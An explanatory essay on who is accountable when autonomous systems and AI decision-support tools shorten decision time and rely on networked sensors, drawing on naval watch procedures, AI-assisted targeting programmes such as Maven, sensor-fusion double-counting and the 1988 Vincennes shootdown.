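# Accountability for Decisions by Autonomous Systems When Time Is Short and Sensors Are Distributed

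## What does accountability require, and how does a watch team provide it?

Accountability for decisions by autonomous systems is the question of who must answer when a machine chooses or recommends an action and someone is harmed. The question arises in air defense, the selection of bombing targets, road traffic, shipping and financial markets. It is difficult because the people in charge may have only minutes or seconds to act, and may know the situation only through a picture that software has assembled from many sensors and databases. Armed forces had human crews in mind when they wrote most of their rules on accountability for using weapons. A warship's duty crew is a good example of what those rules require of people, because the US Navy publishes them in detail and such crews have long worked from instruments.

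### The meaning of accountability

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organization, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday political usage, in which "accountable" often means little more than trustworthy or well run, and an outsider can check whether it applies. A forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office, and it need not be the actor's employer. A captain who appears before an inquiry after a collision is accountable in this sense. Merely publishing a statement would not be enough, because no particular body would have the power to question the captain about it. For the same reason,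 Bovens treated transparency as a help to accountability but not a substitute for it.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens included consequences because, he argued, the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. The sanction only has to be possible, so an inquiry can hold an officer fully to account and then clear the officer of any fault.

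Accountability is easy to confuse with moral responsibility, legal liability and discipline. Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame or praise, which philosophers usually tie to what the person knew and could control. It does not require a forum, since a lookout who sleeps through an uneventful night has done wrong even if nobody ever asks about it. Legal liability is exposure to a penalty or damages under the law, and it can exist without personal fault, as when an employer pays for an employee's accident. Discipline is a superior's power to punish a subordinate for breaking orders or neglecting a duty. Courts and disciplinary hearings can serve as forums in Bovens's sense, but the three ideas can apply to different people. For example, a captain may lose command because of a mistake by a sailor the captain never met, even if there was no crime and the captain deserves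 little moral blame.

Actors give their account after the fact, but Bovens observed that accountability also works through prevention and anticipation. People who expect questions prepare for them, and much of a warship's routine is preparation of this kind.

### A warship's combat information center

The combat information center (CIC) is the room where a ship's crew turns radar echoes, radio traffic and other reports into a picture of the ship's surroundings and directs the ship's weapons. The people on duty at the ship's stations form a watch team, in which each person has a set task and reports to an officer who decides. This arrangement was already in use in the Second World War, when the US Navy's *Radar Bulletin No. 6 (RADSIX) CIC Manual* placed the room, at general quarters (battle stations), under an experienced officer called the "evaluator".

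The current rules are in the US Navy's *OPNAVINST 3120.32D* (2012), its instruction on ship organization. The US Navy Bureau of Medicine and Surgery's *Standard Organization Code Policy* (2026) still lists that instruction among its references. The US Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an older information sheet for junior officers, gives more detail on the individual stations, though the stations' names vary with the ship and its equipment.

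Suppose an unknown aircraft comes into range. Enlisted sailors at radar consoles detect it and open a track, the combat system's running record of one object's number, position, motion and assigned identity. An identification operator works out what it is with the help of IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. A supervisor oversees both stations and is accountable for the accuracy of the contact data. The electronic warfare supervisor listens for radar emissions from the contact and must report any threatening emitter at once. The CIC watch officer supervises the room, evaluates incoming information and sends the result to the bridge and the weapons stations.

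More senior officers decide whether to fire. The tactical action officer (TAO) represents the commanding officer in the tactical use and defense of the ship. The TAO is the main evaluator in the combat information center (CIC), must immediately inform the commanding officer of any potential threat, and directs the weapons with the commanding officer's authorization. According to the US Navy sheet, the commanding officer designates each TAO in writing and usually grants weapons release authority. A weapons coordinator then passes the firing order to the gun or missile team, by voice or electronically. Under the TAO's direction, the combat systems coordinator enters and changes the system's "doctrine", the stored rules by which the combat system handles contacts and weapons. By setting these rules, the crew decides part of its response before any aircraft appears.

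Watches normally last four hours, and the US Navy prescribes the handover almost word for word. The relief arrives half an hour early, inspects the station and reads the log entries made since their last watch. The person on duty describes the tactical situation, broken equipment and any orders not yet carried out, and answers questions. The relief says "I relieve you" only when fully satisfied, and responsibility passes at that moment. A relief who finds something seriously wrong must decline to take over until the commanding officer or another competent authority has given guidance. Two key people in the same area may not change over at the same time, because a crew handles emergencies and tactical decisions less well during a handover. The procedure also helps any later inquiry, because each station has one identifiable holder at any time.

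In naval usage, "forceful backup" is every watch member's duty to speak up about a suspected error, whatever the rank of the person making it, and to press the point until someone deals with it. Some of the instruction's rules have the same purpose, though the phrase does not come from it. If the TAO orders a maneuver that the officer of the deck, who runs the ship from the bridge, believes would put the ship in immediate danger, the officer of the deck must decline the order and tell the commanding officer at once. The executive officer, the second in command, must relieve the TAO if he or she judges it necessary. These explicit powers belong to officers, so a radar operator who doubts a target's identity relies on the general duty of all watchstanders to inform the right people promptly, and on a TAO willing to listen.

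The commanding officer stands above all of them. Article 0802 of the US Navy's *United States Navy Regulations* (1990) makes this officer's responsibility for the command "absolute", except where a competent authority has relieved him or her of it or the regulations provide otherwise. Commanding officers may delegate the execution of details, but they remain responsible for the safety and efficiency of the whole command. Under Article 0103, the regulations have the sanction of law on duty, responsibility and authority.

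The rule is practical because the commanding officer sets the watches, approves the people who stand them and decides how much authority the TAO holds, so an error on watch often reflects one of those choices. Making one person answerable also keeps an inquiry from ending with sailors blaming one another. But "responsibility" here means a duty attached to a post, and it does not establish that the commanding officer deserves blame. It also differs from command responsibility, the criminal doctrine under which superiors answer for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about. A commanding officer who was asleep at the time can explain the decision only from what the watch team saw, did and wrote down. That dependence matters in any mistaken firing, such as when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in December 2024.

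### Four assumptions

The Navy's rules make sense only if a decision on board normally meets four conditions. These conditions follow from what the rules require people to do, though the regulations do not list them.

*Someone observed the situation.* Observing in a combat information center has always meant reading an instrument, so this assumption is weaker than it sounds. But each operator sits at a particular radar and must report changes in its performance, and the crew keeps a performance log for each set. Investigators who want to know why the ship treated a contact as hostile can therefore find a person who watched it and ask what appeared on the screen and how well the equipment was working.

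Accountability requires that someone had time to judge. The watch officer's evaluation, the tactical action officer's (TAO's) decision and a colleague's objection each take time and mostly happen one after another. When there is less time, the crew has to shorten or skip steps. Investigators can still check whether the TAO followed procedure, but they learn little about the TAO's judgment, because the TAO hardly exercised any.

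*Someone could stop the action.* Forceful backup is useful only if a person can object before the missile leaves and can reach somebody with the authority and the means to halt the launch. If nobody can halt it, a forum may still punish the person on watch, but for an outcome that person could not have prevented. Any real fault would lie in an earlier decision, perhaps the one to put the weapon in a mode nobody could interrupt.

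*Investigators can reconstruct the decision.* Accountability includes "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility," according to the political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*. Ships keep records with this in mind. The CIC watch officer signs the watch log to certify it, operators record the time, bearing and range at which each surface contact appears and fades, and a ship usually tapes its radio circuits. The US Navy forbids erasures in the deck and engineering logs. If the commanding officer orders a change that the log-keeper believes is wrong, the log-keeper need not make it, and the commanding officer must enter the remark over his or her own signature. This protects a junior sailor's account from being altered by the commanding officer, who has the strongest motive to change it.

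None of the four holds perfectly even for an all-human crew. Tired operators misread screens, and logs omit what people were thinking. Automation changes this only in degree until a machine does the observing or judging on its own. An inquiry may then find no person who can answer a given question.

### How machines enter the chain

An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, selects and carries out actions without further human input. In its automatic mode, for example, the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships at close range, detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles. A decision-support system gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions, but leaves the formal decision to a person. For example, software might rank buildings as possible targets for an analyst.

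A second pair of terms describes the person's role. People are *in the loop* if they must approve each action, as when a drone proposes an attack and waits for its operator to accept or reject it. People are *on the loop* if the machine acts unless someone stops it, as when an air-defense crew sets its battery to fire automatically and stays ready to halt it. A crew can change the same equipment from one arrangement to the other by flipping a switch, so knowing which weapon was used is not enough to determine how much control its crew had on a given day.

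Both kinds of system work along the kill chain, the military sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. For the unknown aircraft, the steps are the radar operator's detection, tracking, identification, the TAO's order, the launch, and the check on whether the missile hit. Decision-support software can take over the early steps while a person still gives the order. For this reason, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2025), compared autonomous weapons and decision-support systems across the phases of the targeting cycle and examined reliability, human–machine interaction and legal responsibility for both.

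Holland Michel (2024) concluded in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* that responsibility for a decision made jointly by a person and a machine may in some instances be harder to assign than responsibility for launching a fully autonomous weapon. Diplomats have given most of their attention to weapons that fire on their own, as the Asser Institute's *Decision Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* and SIPRI both noted. That focus seems reasonable at first, since a recommendation harms nobody until a person acts on it, and that person can be called to explain. But Holland Michel argued that the user often cannot detect a machine's error or know when its biases affect the case at hand. It would be unreasonable to hold users responsible for harm from an error that nobody in their position could have found. Engineers who tested the system in good faith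 did not know of the flaw either. A mistake at the analysis stage can also affect the value that planners give a target, and then the strike, even if everyone acted properly on what the previous step supplied.

Part of this goes too far. Good faith does not excuse engineers who failed to test for a fault that competent testing would have exposed, or a commander who adopted the software without asking how often it was wrong. But the central point still holds. An officer who approved a strike can say that the system ranked the building highly and that nothing looked wrong. If that is all the officer knows, the forum has heard why the officer approved the strike but not why the system ranked the building highly. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) calls the underlying condition "distributed agency", meaning that people and machines share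 the work of choosing and acting, in proportions that vary from one practice to another.

Holland Michel uses "accountability surface" to mean the degree to which anyone can hold the people involved in a use of force accountable for undue harm. He adapted the phrase from "attack surface", the extent to which a computer system is open to hacking, though a large accountability surface is desirable. The idea covers every earlier choice that shaped the final one. Somebody sent the drone to that area because of somebody else's intelligence report. On a ship, somebody qualified the TAO, entered the doctrine settings and accepted the radar as fit for use. Holland Michel offered no way to measure the surface, so the term is most useful for asking whether a new tool will widen or narrow the set of people who can be held accountable.

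Accountability requires that each human choice have someone responsible for it who can explain it. Adding more human choices does not by itself achieve this. In 2018 a United Nations expert group discussed a diagram of the points at which people influence an autonomous weapon, from development through testing to use. Holland Michel warned that more such points could make it harder to find out who was responsible. A commanding officer who authorized automatic fire before the watch began can defend that order at an inquiry, even if nobody could have intervened in the last few seconds. An officer who approved the top entry on a ranked list can defend the ranking only if someone kept a record of how the software produced it.

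## How do autonomous systems shorten the time for a human decision?

The decision window runs from when a person can first judge a situation to the last moment that judgment can change the outcome. A fast weapon already on its way shortens the window. Automation shortens it when software finishes its steps before a person can follow them. Commanders can also shorten it by demanding more actions per hour (ordered tempo).

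An attacker shortens the time for a decision only through physical facts such as a missile's speed, which a gunner cannot be asked to justify. Automation and the ordered tempo also shorten it, but these are choices made on the crew's own side, and an inquiry can ask the people who bought the software and set the pace to justify them.

Physics most clearly limits the time for a human decision when a system defends against projectiles already in flight. Trophy, a system mounted on armored vehicles, destroys incoming rocket-propelled grenades within milliseconds, and counter-rocket batteries fire within seconds of radar detection. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an analysis from a US policy group, exempts both from the minimum review time it proposes for other lethal decisions. Aegis, the combat system on US destroyers, and Patriot, a land-based air-defense system,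 also act within seconds, though their supervisors can still intervene.

A crew can feel pressure to decide quickly even when nobody is attacking. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, and ARI puts the time from detection to impact at under ten seconds. The Tornado was friendly, so the urgency came from a mistaken identification.

A pace set by leaders can look like a technical goal. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that US Army leaders hope firing units will one day choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. If 20 people shared that work and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The Air Force is under similar pressure. Col. John Ohlund, who leads its battle-management experiments, said the Pentagon's command-and-control plan "demands that we make better, timelier decisions" (Edwards, 2026, *Air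 Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*).

### How much warning a ship gets

A ship's radar cannot see past the curve of the Earth, so a missile that flies low stays hidden until it comes over the horizon. The greatest distance at which the radar has a clear line to the missile, in kilometers, is about

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ is the height of the antenna and h₂ the height of the missile, both in meters. The formula adds two distances, from the antenna to the horizon and from the horizon to the missile. Each comes from ordinary geometry: from height h, the horizon lies about √(2Rh) away, where R is the radius of the Earth. Radar engineers use four-thirds of the true radius because the lower atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward, and this produces the factor 4.12.

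A radar with its antenna at 16 meters can first detect a missile flying at 4 meters when the missile comes over the horizon, about 25 km away. At 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in 82 seconds. At 1,000 meters per second, it arrives in 25 seconds.

The crew cannot spend all that time deciding. Suppose, using invented figures, that they need ten seconds to establish and identify the track. Their interceptor flies at 600 meters per second and must hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship. It needs about eight seconds to cover that distance, so it must launch that long before the missile reaches that point. This leaves the crew about 47 seconds to judge the slower missile and about one second to judge the faster one.

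A radar aircraft 8,000 meters above the ship extends the line of sight to about 377 km. The table uses the same invented tracking and interception figures for both sensors.

| Sensor | Missile speed | Time to impact | Time left to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's antenna at 16 m | 300 m/s | 82 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Ship's antenna at 16 m | 1,000 m/s | 25 seconds | 1 second |
| Aircraft at 8,000 m | 300 m/s | 21 minutes | 20 minutes |
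| Aircraft at 8,000 m | 1,000 m/s | 6.3 minutes | 5.9 minutes |

With one second left, nobody in the combat information center has time to consider whether to fire, so an inquiry has to examine the earlier order that put the ship's weapons in automatic mode.

The aircraft's figures are upper limits. Its radar may fail to pick out a small missile against the waves at that range, and the enemy may launch from much closer. Even so, a networked sensor can give the crew extra minutes, and it is the main way technology lengthens the time for a decision. But for most of those 20 minutes the missile is below the ship's own horizon, so the tactical action officer can't observe it directly and has to trust a track from another crew's radar, sent over a data link.

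### When software finishes first

The US Air Force has tested the effect of automation in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second experiment, in the summer of 2025, seven software teams had two weeks to build planning tools. The Air Force then compared crews working with and without the tools as they matched available weapons to identified targets.

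Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told reporters that AI software produced ten attack plans in roughly eight seconds, while staff using traditional methods wrote three in about 16 minutes (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). At those rates, the software was about 400 times as fast. But some of the software's plans would not have worked. The general described the errors as subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. An officer would probably notice a plan that sent tanks on an air mission, but finding the wrong sensor takes expertise and time.

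The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), rated the software's accuracy as equal to that of people. Both descriptions can be true if the human plans also had flaws, as the third experiment suggests. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that only 48 percent of human plans in that experiment were viable, and that people took around 19 minutes to produce them. The best software took under a minute, and 97 percent of its plans were viable. This compares the best tool with typical human performance, so the gap for an average tool may be smaller. Organizers also had to add weather effects by hand because the simulation was limited, and weather was Claude's example of the earlier tools' mistakes.

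Checking the software's plans can use up much of the time it saves. If an officer needs two minutes to check each of the ten plans from the second experiment, the job takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write three plans themselves. The officer could check only the top three in six minutes, but the other seven would then be rejected on the software's ranking alone. The problem grows as the software produces more options. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in one hour, and a person who spent a minute on each solution from one company would need more than 100 hours.

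An essay in War on the Rocks, an outlet on military strategy, uses the phrase "triage trap" for software that determines which options a commander sees. A commander who chooses from those options cannot tell an inquiry why the software never showed a safer plan.

### Strikes per day and time per target

In the first 24 hours of the war that the United States began against Iran on February 28, 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets. The War on the Rocks essay divides the day by a thousand strikes and concludes that this leaves "roughly eighty-six seconds per targeting decision," but that figure is the average interval between strikes. It would equal the time for a decision only if a single person or team reviewed every target, one at a time, on the day of the strike. If 50 reviewers worked in parallel around the clock, each could spend 72 minutes on a target without slowing the campaign.

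Reviewer-hours are a better unit. If 1,000 targets each needed ten minutes of one reviewer's attention, the review would take about 167 reviewer-hours. Twenty people could finish in a little over eight hours, and seven desks staffed day and night could finish within 24 hours. If an intelligence analyst, a lawyer and the approving officer each needed ten minutes per target, the total would rise to 500 reviewer-hours. A commander can work this out before ordering a thousand strikes, and an inquiry can check afterward whether enough people were on duty.

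Much of the review may also have taken place long before. Armed forces draw up target lists in peacetime, and a strike on the first day of a war can come from a file that analysts completed months or years earlier. In that case, lack of time may not be the problem, and the greater danger is that the information is out of date. That possibility matters for the strike on a school in Minab that same day.

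The pace later fell. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites an estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. As a campaign uses up its prepared list, more of its targets are new, so reviewers may have less time for each target on a quiet day in the fourth week than they had for targets struck on the first day.

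A few reports address review time directly. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?*, from a Canadian disarmament group, cites press reporting that some targeting decisions in Gaza took as little as 20 seconds, during which the human reviewer only confirmed that the person was male. The reporting cannot show how common such decisions were, but unlike a daily total, it describes what a reviewer did and for how long.

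### Claims about AI-assisted targeting

Most current claims about speed concern the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of a 2017 project to help analysts search drone video. In 2024, it drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. Image-recognition software marks possible targets on a map, and the system ranks the aircraft or other units that could strike them. A user can order the strike from the same screen. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) gives the number of users as more than 100,000, compared with more than 20,000 reported in May 2025.

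*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the 1,000 targets of the first day of the war in Iran as ten times what was possible before Maven. The article does not give the earlier figure or explain how it was measured. The number of targets hit in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range, so a larger force would hit more with the same software. Newsmax reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

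In late 2024, the Pentagon added large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to Maven. According to CSIS, an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models made targeting five times faster. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites Manson for a rise in capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. These are probably two versions of the same claim, so the second report adds little support. Both describe how many targets the system can process. The campaign in Iran averaged far fewer strikes than that, so something other than the software presumably limited the pace for most of the war.

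Probasco's comparison of staff sizes is the best-known evidence from exercises. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers find possible targets, identify them, discard the unlawful ones, rank the rest and assign them to firing units, first in simulations and finally with live rounds at practice targets. With about 20 people, the corps reportedly matched the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Probasco relied on unattributed interviews and one exercise her team observed, and she did not quantify the match. CSIS repeats the comparison as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity but has no separate evidence. A practice range also lacks the hardest part of targeting, which is working out who else might be near a target.

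If the figure is roughly right, the smaller staff affects accountability as well as cost, because a cell of 20 has far fewer people who might notice a mistake or later describe what happened. But many of the 2,000 may have done clerical work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and those transfers must have introduced errors.

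Newer experiments have not established that faster decisions make strikes in war more accurate. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reported that the Air Force again observed faster decisions in a combined experiment called MASH. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. Shabibi could not isolate the software's effect because the number of strikes that used it is still classified.

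### What happens to the time saved

The case for speed is strongest when it saves lives. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee in May 2026 that his staff had begun using AI tools on the first day of the Iran war to warn aircrews of threats. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, reported that people would have needed 20 to 30 minutes to get the intelligence to a cockpit, while the new method took two or three seconds. Conley said he had data showing the tool had saved many aircraft, but in Seck's account he gave no number.

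In this example, automation gave the pilot more time, because a warning that arrives 20 minutes sooner lets the crew turn away before they are in danger. It left less time for the people responsible for releasing intelligence to crews. They had once handled each release, but now they stood "on the loop" while the tools converted Top Secret intelligence to the lower Secret level so that crews could receive it. A mistake at this step could expose a source, but a delay could lead to the loss of an aircraft.

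Some targets also disappear quickly. The War on the Rocks essay describes a hypothetical enemy commander in a house near an important cultural site. He is responsible for many deaths but is also in secret talks about a ceasefire, and he is about to leave for an unknown destination. Software that finds him ten minutes sooner gives the officer in charge ten more minutes to weigh the strike against the talks. The software cannot make this choice, because no formula gives the value of a ceasefire. If the officer takes too long, the commander escapes, but the officer's own unit does not necessarily come under fire, as a ship does when a missile is approaching.

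Slow decisions also harm the whole campaign. Adm. Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said that AI tools let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react," according to Klare. Russia appears to have reached a similar view in Ukraine. Analysts attribute its new battlefield information system, Svod, partly to officers' failure to decide in time.

Supporters also argue that machines free people to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven at its start, recalled that his profession once spent 97 percent of its time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. Henley reports that a Canadian officer in the third DASH experiment expected AI to leave more time for "the human aspects of warfare." Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* quotes a similar opinion from the Air Force's research laboratory that a well-designed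 team of people and machines frees an operator's mental resources.

Critics reply that armed forces usually put the saved time toward more targets. The first DASH experiment partly supports them. Breaking Defense reported that AI tools made a command staff's decisions seven times faster and that the staff dealt with twice as many problems. Taken literally, those figures mean that twice the problems would fill less than a third of the original hours, so the staff could have handled more work and still thought longer about each case. After the second experiment, however, Ohlund praised the higher volume of output because it gave commanders "options to execute multiple kill chains simultaneously," according to the Department of War.

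Superiors also encourage faster decisions through what they measure. According to Probasco, Gen. Michael Kurilla, who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps, judged its developers by targeting efficiency. This was sensible for a new tool that had to prove useful, but it made the developers answerable for speed. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, warns against relying on such numbers and recalls the US "body count" in Vietnam, which measured success by the number of enemy dead.

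Better detection also creates decisions that nobody would otherwise have faced. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, which gave the ground commander one more possible threat to judge in the middle of the raid. The commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor later told reporters that all three were laborers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim, as Shabibi recounts.

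The critics' most direct testimony comes from Manson's account of an Army artillery targeter. According to GZERO Media, the targeter was skeptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, with little idea why the machine had chosen them. This is one man's recollection and doesn't show how most users behave. But witnesses raised a similar concern before Congress in September 2026, warning that human approval may not be enough to secure human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

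Cukor's percentages come from memory rather than measurement, but they allow a rough test of the two positions. If software removed all the data collection and nothing else changed, analysts would have about 33 times as long to think about each target. With ten times as many targets, they would have about three times as long as before. With 50 times as many, the product of the tenfold and fivefold claims for Maven, they would have only two-thirds as long. Cutting staff has the same effect as adding targets. If 20 people did the work of 2,000, each target would get a third of the analysis it once had. AI can therefore free time for judgment only if commanders limit the number of targets and keep enough people to review them.

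## What changes when networked sensors replace direct observation?

A radar aircraft can give a ship minutes of extra warning, but the ship's crew must then judge a track that someone else's equipment produced. Distributed sensing builds a picture of events from several separate sensors, data links and databases. Comparing sensors can reveal an error in one of them, but there are also more steps between a detected aircraft and the symbol on an officer's screen, and each step has its own typical error.

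### From a radar echo to a symbol

Suppose an airliner takes off 80 km from a warship. The ship's radar sends out radio energy, and software infers that an object exists if the returning energy is concentrated enough (Hew, 2017, *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*). The typical error in detection is to miss the aircraft, for instance because a hill hides it. Engineers can make the software respond to weaker echoes, but it will then report more objects that do not exist. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) describes false targets on Patriot crews' screens when other batteries operated nearby.

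The software must next decide whether the detection belongs to an existing track. It predicts each tracked aircraft's current position and accepts a detection that is close enough. Suppose a second ship also detects the airliner from 80 km away, but its antenna points one degree off. That ship will place the airliner about 1.4 km from its true position. Software that accepts a match only within 1 km will show one airliner as two aircraft. Widening the limit to 3 km removes the duplicate, but the software may then merge two real aircraft flying 2 km apart.

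Ships and aircraft exchange this information over radio networks. US and allied forces share tracks and orders on Link 16, an encrypted network. The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability shares the radar measurements themselves, which are precise enough for one ship to fire at a target that only another ship's radar can detect.

Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is where. If two independent measurements each have a typical error of 100 meters, their average has a typical error of about 71 meters. If the second is a copy of the first, the error is still 100 meters, but software that treats them as independent will report 71. Fusion can do more harm when it wrongly merges the tracks of two aircraft, because the combined track may have the position of one and the identity of the other.

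A crew identifies aircraft partly by their identification friend or foe (IFF) replies. Civilian airliners reply in Mode III, which air traffic controllers use, while Mode II is military. The typical identification error is a label that stays on a track after the evidence for it is gone. Databases can also hold outdated information, which is a suspected cause of the strike on the school in Minab.

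If a data link fails, the software may keep moving a track's symbol across the screen along its last known course. An airliner flying at 800 km/h covers almost 7 km in 30 seconds and may turn in that time, but its symbol looks current unless the display shows how old the data is. Failed equipment contributed to the Gettysburg shootdown, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025).

### How one report can count twice

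A network can also mislead a crew even when every sensor works. Suppose 10 percent of contacts like this one are hostile, so the odds are 1 to 9. The ship then receives a report that is nine times as likely if the aircraft is hostile as if it is harmless. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, multiplies the odds by nine, which raises the chance that the aircraft is hostile to 50 percent.

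Suppose an allied ship receives the same report and passes it on under its own name. Software that treats the copy as independent multiplies the odds by nine again. The odds become 9 to 1, and the screen shows 90 percent. The crew has learned nothing new, so the correct figure is still 50 percent. Another copy would raise the displayed figure to almost 99 percent.

Suppose 10 of 100 aircraft are hostile, and the report occurs for nine of those 10 and for nine of the 90 harmless ones. Copies of the report arrive for the same 18 aircraft, so they don't help distinguish hostile aircraft from harmless ones. A crew that fires whenever the screen shows a 90 percent chance that an aircraft is hostile would expect about two mistakes in 18 firings, but would make nine.

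If the second report came from a different sensor with unrelated errors, 90 percent would be right. A crew therefore cannot judge the figure without its provenance, the record of where the data came from, when it was collected and what people or software did to it afterward. Many reports are only partly independent. A second operator who reads the same radar may catch a colleague's misreading, but not a fault in the radar itself. If their agreement is only one and a half times as likely when the aircraft is hostile as when it is not, the estimate should rise from 50 percent to 60 percent.

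Software can discard copies of a report if every message identifies the original measurement. This safeguard fails when people repeat a report aloud, because listeners may not know whether the speaker has checked it or merely heard it.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used. Rear Adm. William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988). His team could compare the crew's memories with second-by-second tapes of the ship's radar and computer data.

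The crew of the Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats, having opened fire four minutes before the airliner took off. One of the ship's two main guns then jammed, and the crew turned the ship so sharply to aim the other that loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information center. The airliner, which had left 27 minutes late, did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

Vincennes detected the airliner 47 nautical miles (87 km) away. The frigate USS Sides also tracked it, but USS Elmer Montgomery, a frigate about five nautical miles from Vincennes, never detected it. Vincennes lost its data link for 28 seconds, during which the airliner flew about 4 km, but the investigators' timeline does not connect the gap to a mistake.

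The misidentification began at the IFF console, where the operator had aimed the query at the airport. The equipment did not follow a moving aircraft unless he adjusted it by hand. He received a single Mode II reply with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because signals traveled unusually far in that day's weather. He announced a possible F-14, and another crew member added that label to the track on the large screen. The main computer recorded only the airliner's civilian code. The ship fired about four minutes after the track was labeled, without having received another military reply.

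The investigators found that the airliner had climbed steadily until the missiles hit it. The aircraft's altitude signals and testimony from people on Sides supported the radar recording, but several people on Vincennes remembered the flight differently.

| Time (GMT) | Distance from Vincennes | Recorded altitude | Crew members' reports or memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | 34 nautical miles | 6,160 feet | "Possible F-14" |
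| 06:52 | 20 nautical miles | 10,000 feet | Two remembered a descent |
| 06:53 | 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | One remembered 7,700 feet |
| 06:54, launch | 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | One remembered 7,800 feet |
| 06:54, impact | 8 nautical miles | 13,500 feet | One remembered 7,000 feet |

A reused track number may explain part of the difference. Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474, while Sides was tracking it as 4131. *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), recounts that the computer matched the two tracks, kept 4131 for the airliner and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet descending toward its carrier. When Capt. Will Rogers, who commanded Vincennes, asked about 4474, his crew answered that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

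The official timeline includes the change of number but does not connect it to the reports of a descent. It also records that at 06:52 an operator briefly selected track 4474, which was then 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the approaching aircraft flying at 445 and 450 knots, although the airliner's recorded speed never exceeded 385. The similar speeds support Cox's account but do not prove it.

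The mix-up does not explain why the tactical information coordinator kept calling out a falling altitude when his own console should have shown a climb. Gen. George Crist, who headed US Central Command, accepted an explanation suggested by a medical team, "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress misperceive evidence that contradicts what they expect. Three colleagues supported the coordinator, but Adm. William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have reached their conclusion independently. If they had merely heard him, treating their agreement as separate evidence would be the same double-counting error, made with spoken reports.

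Lack of time was only part of the problem. About seven minutes passed between detection and the decision to fire, and Rogers knew of the possible threat for roughly three minutes and 40 seconds of that time. Crist put Rogers's "actual decision window" at less than a minute, because Rogers was occupied with the gunboats for most of the earlier period. Rogers held his fire at 20 nautical miles because the ship had detected no fighter radar. His air-defense adviser could have checked the altitude with a glance at his own console, but testified that he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable.

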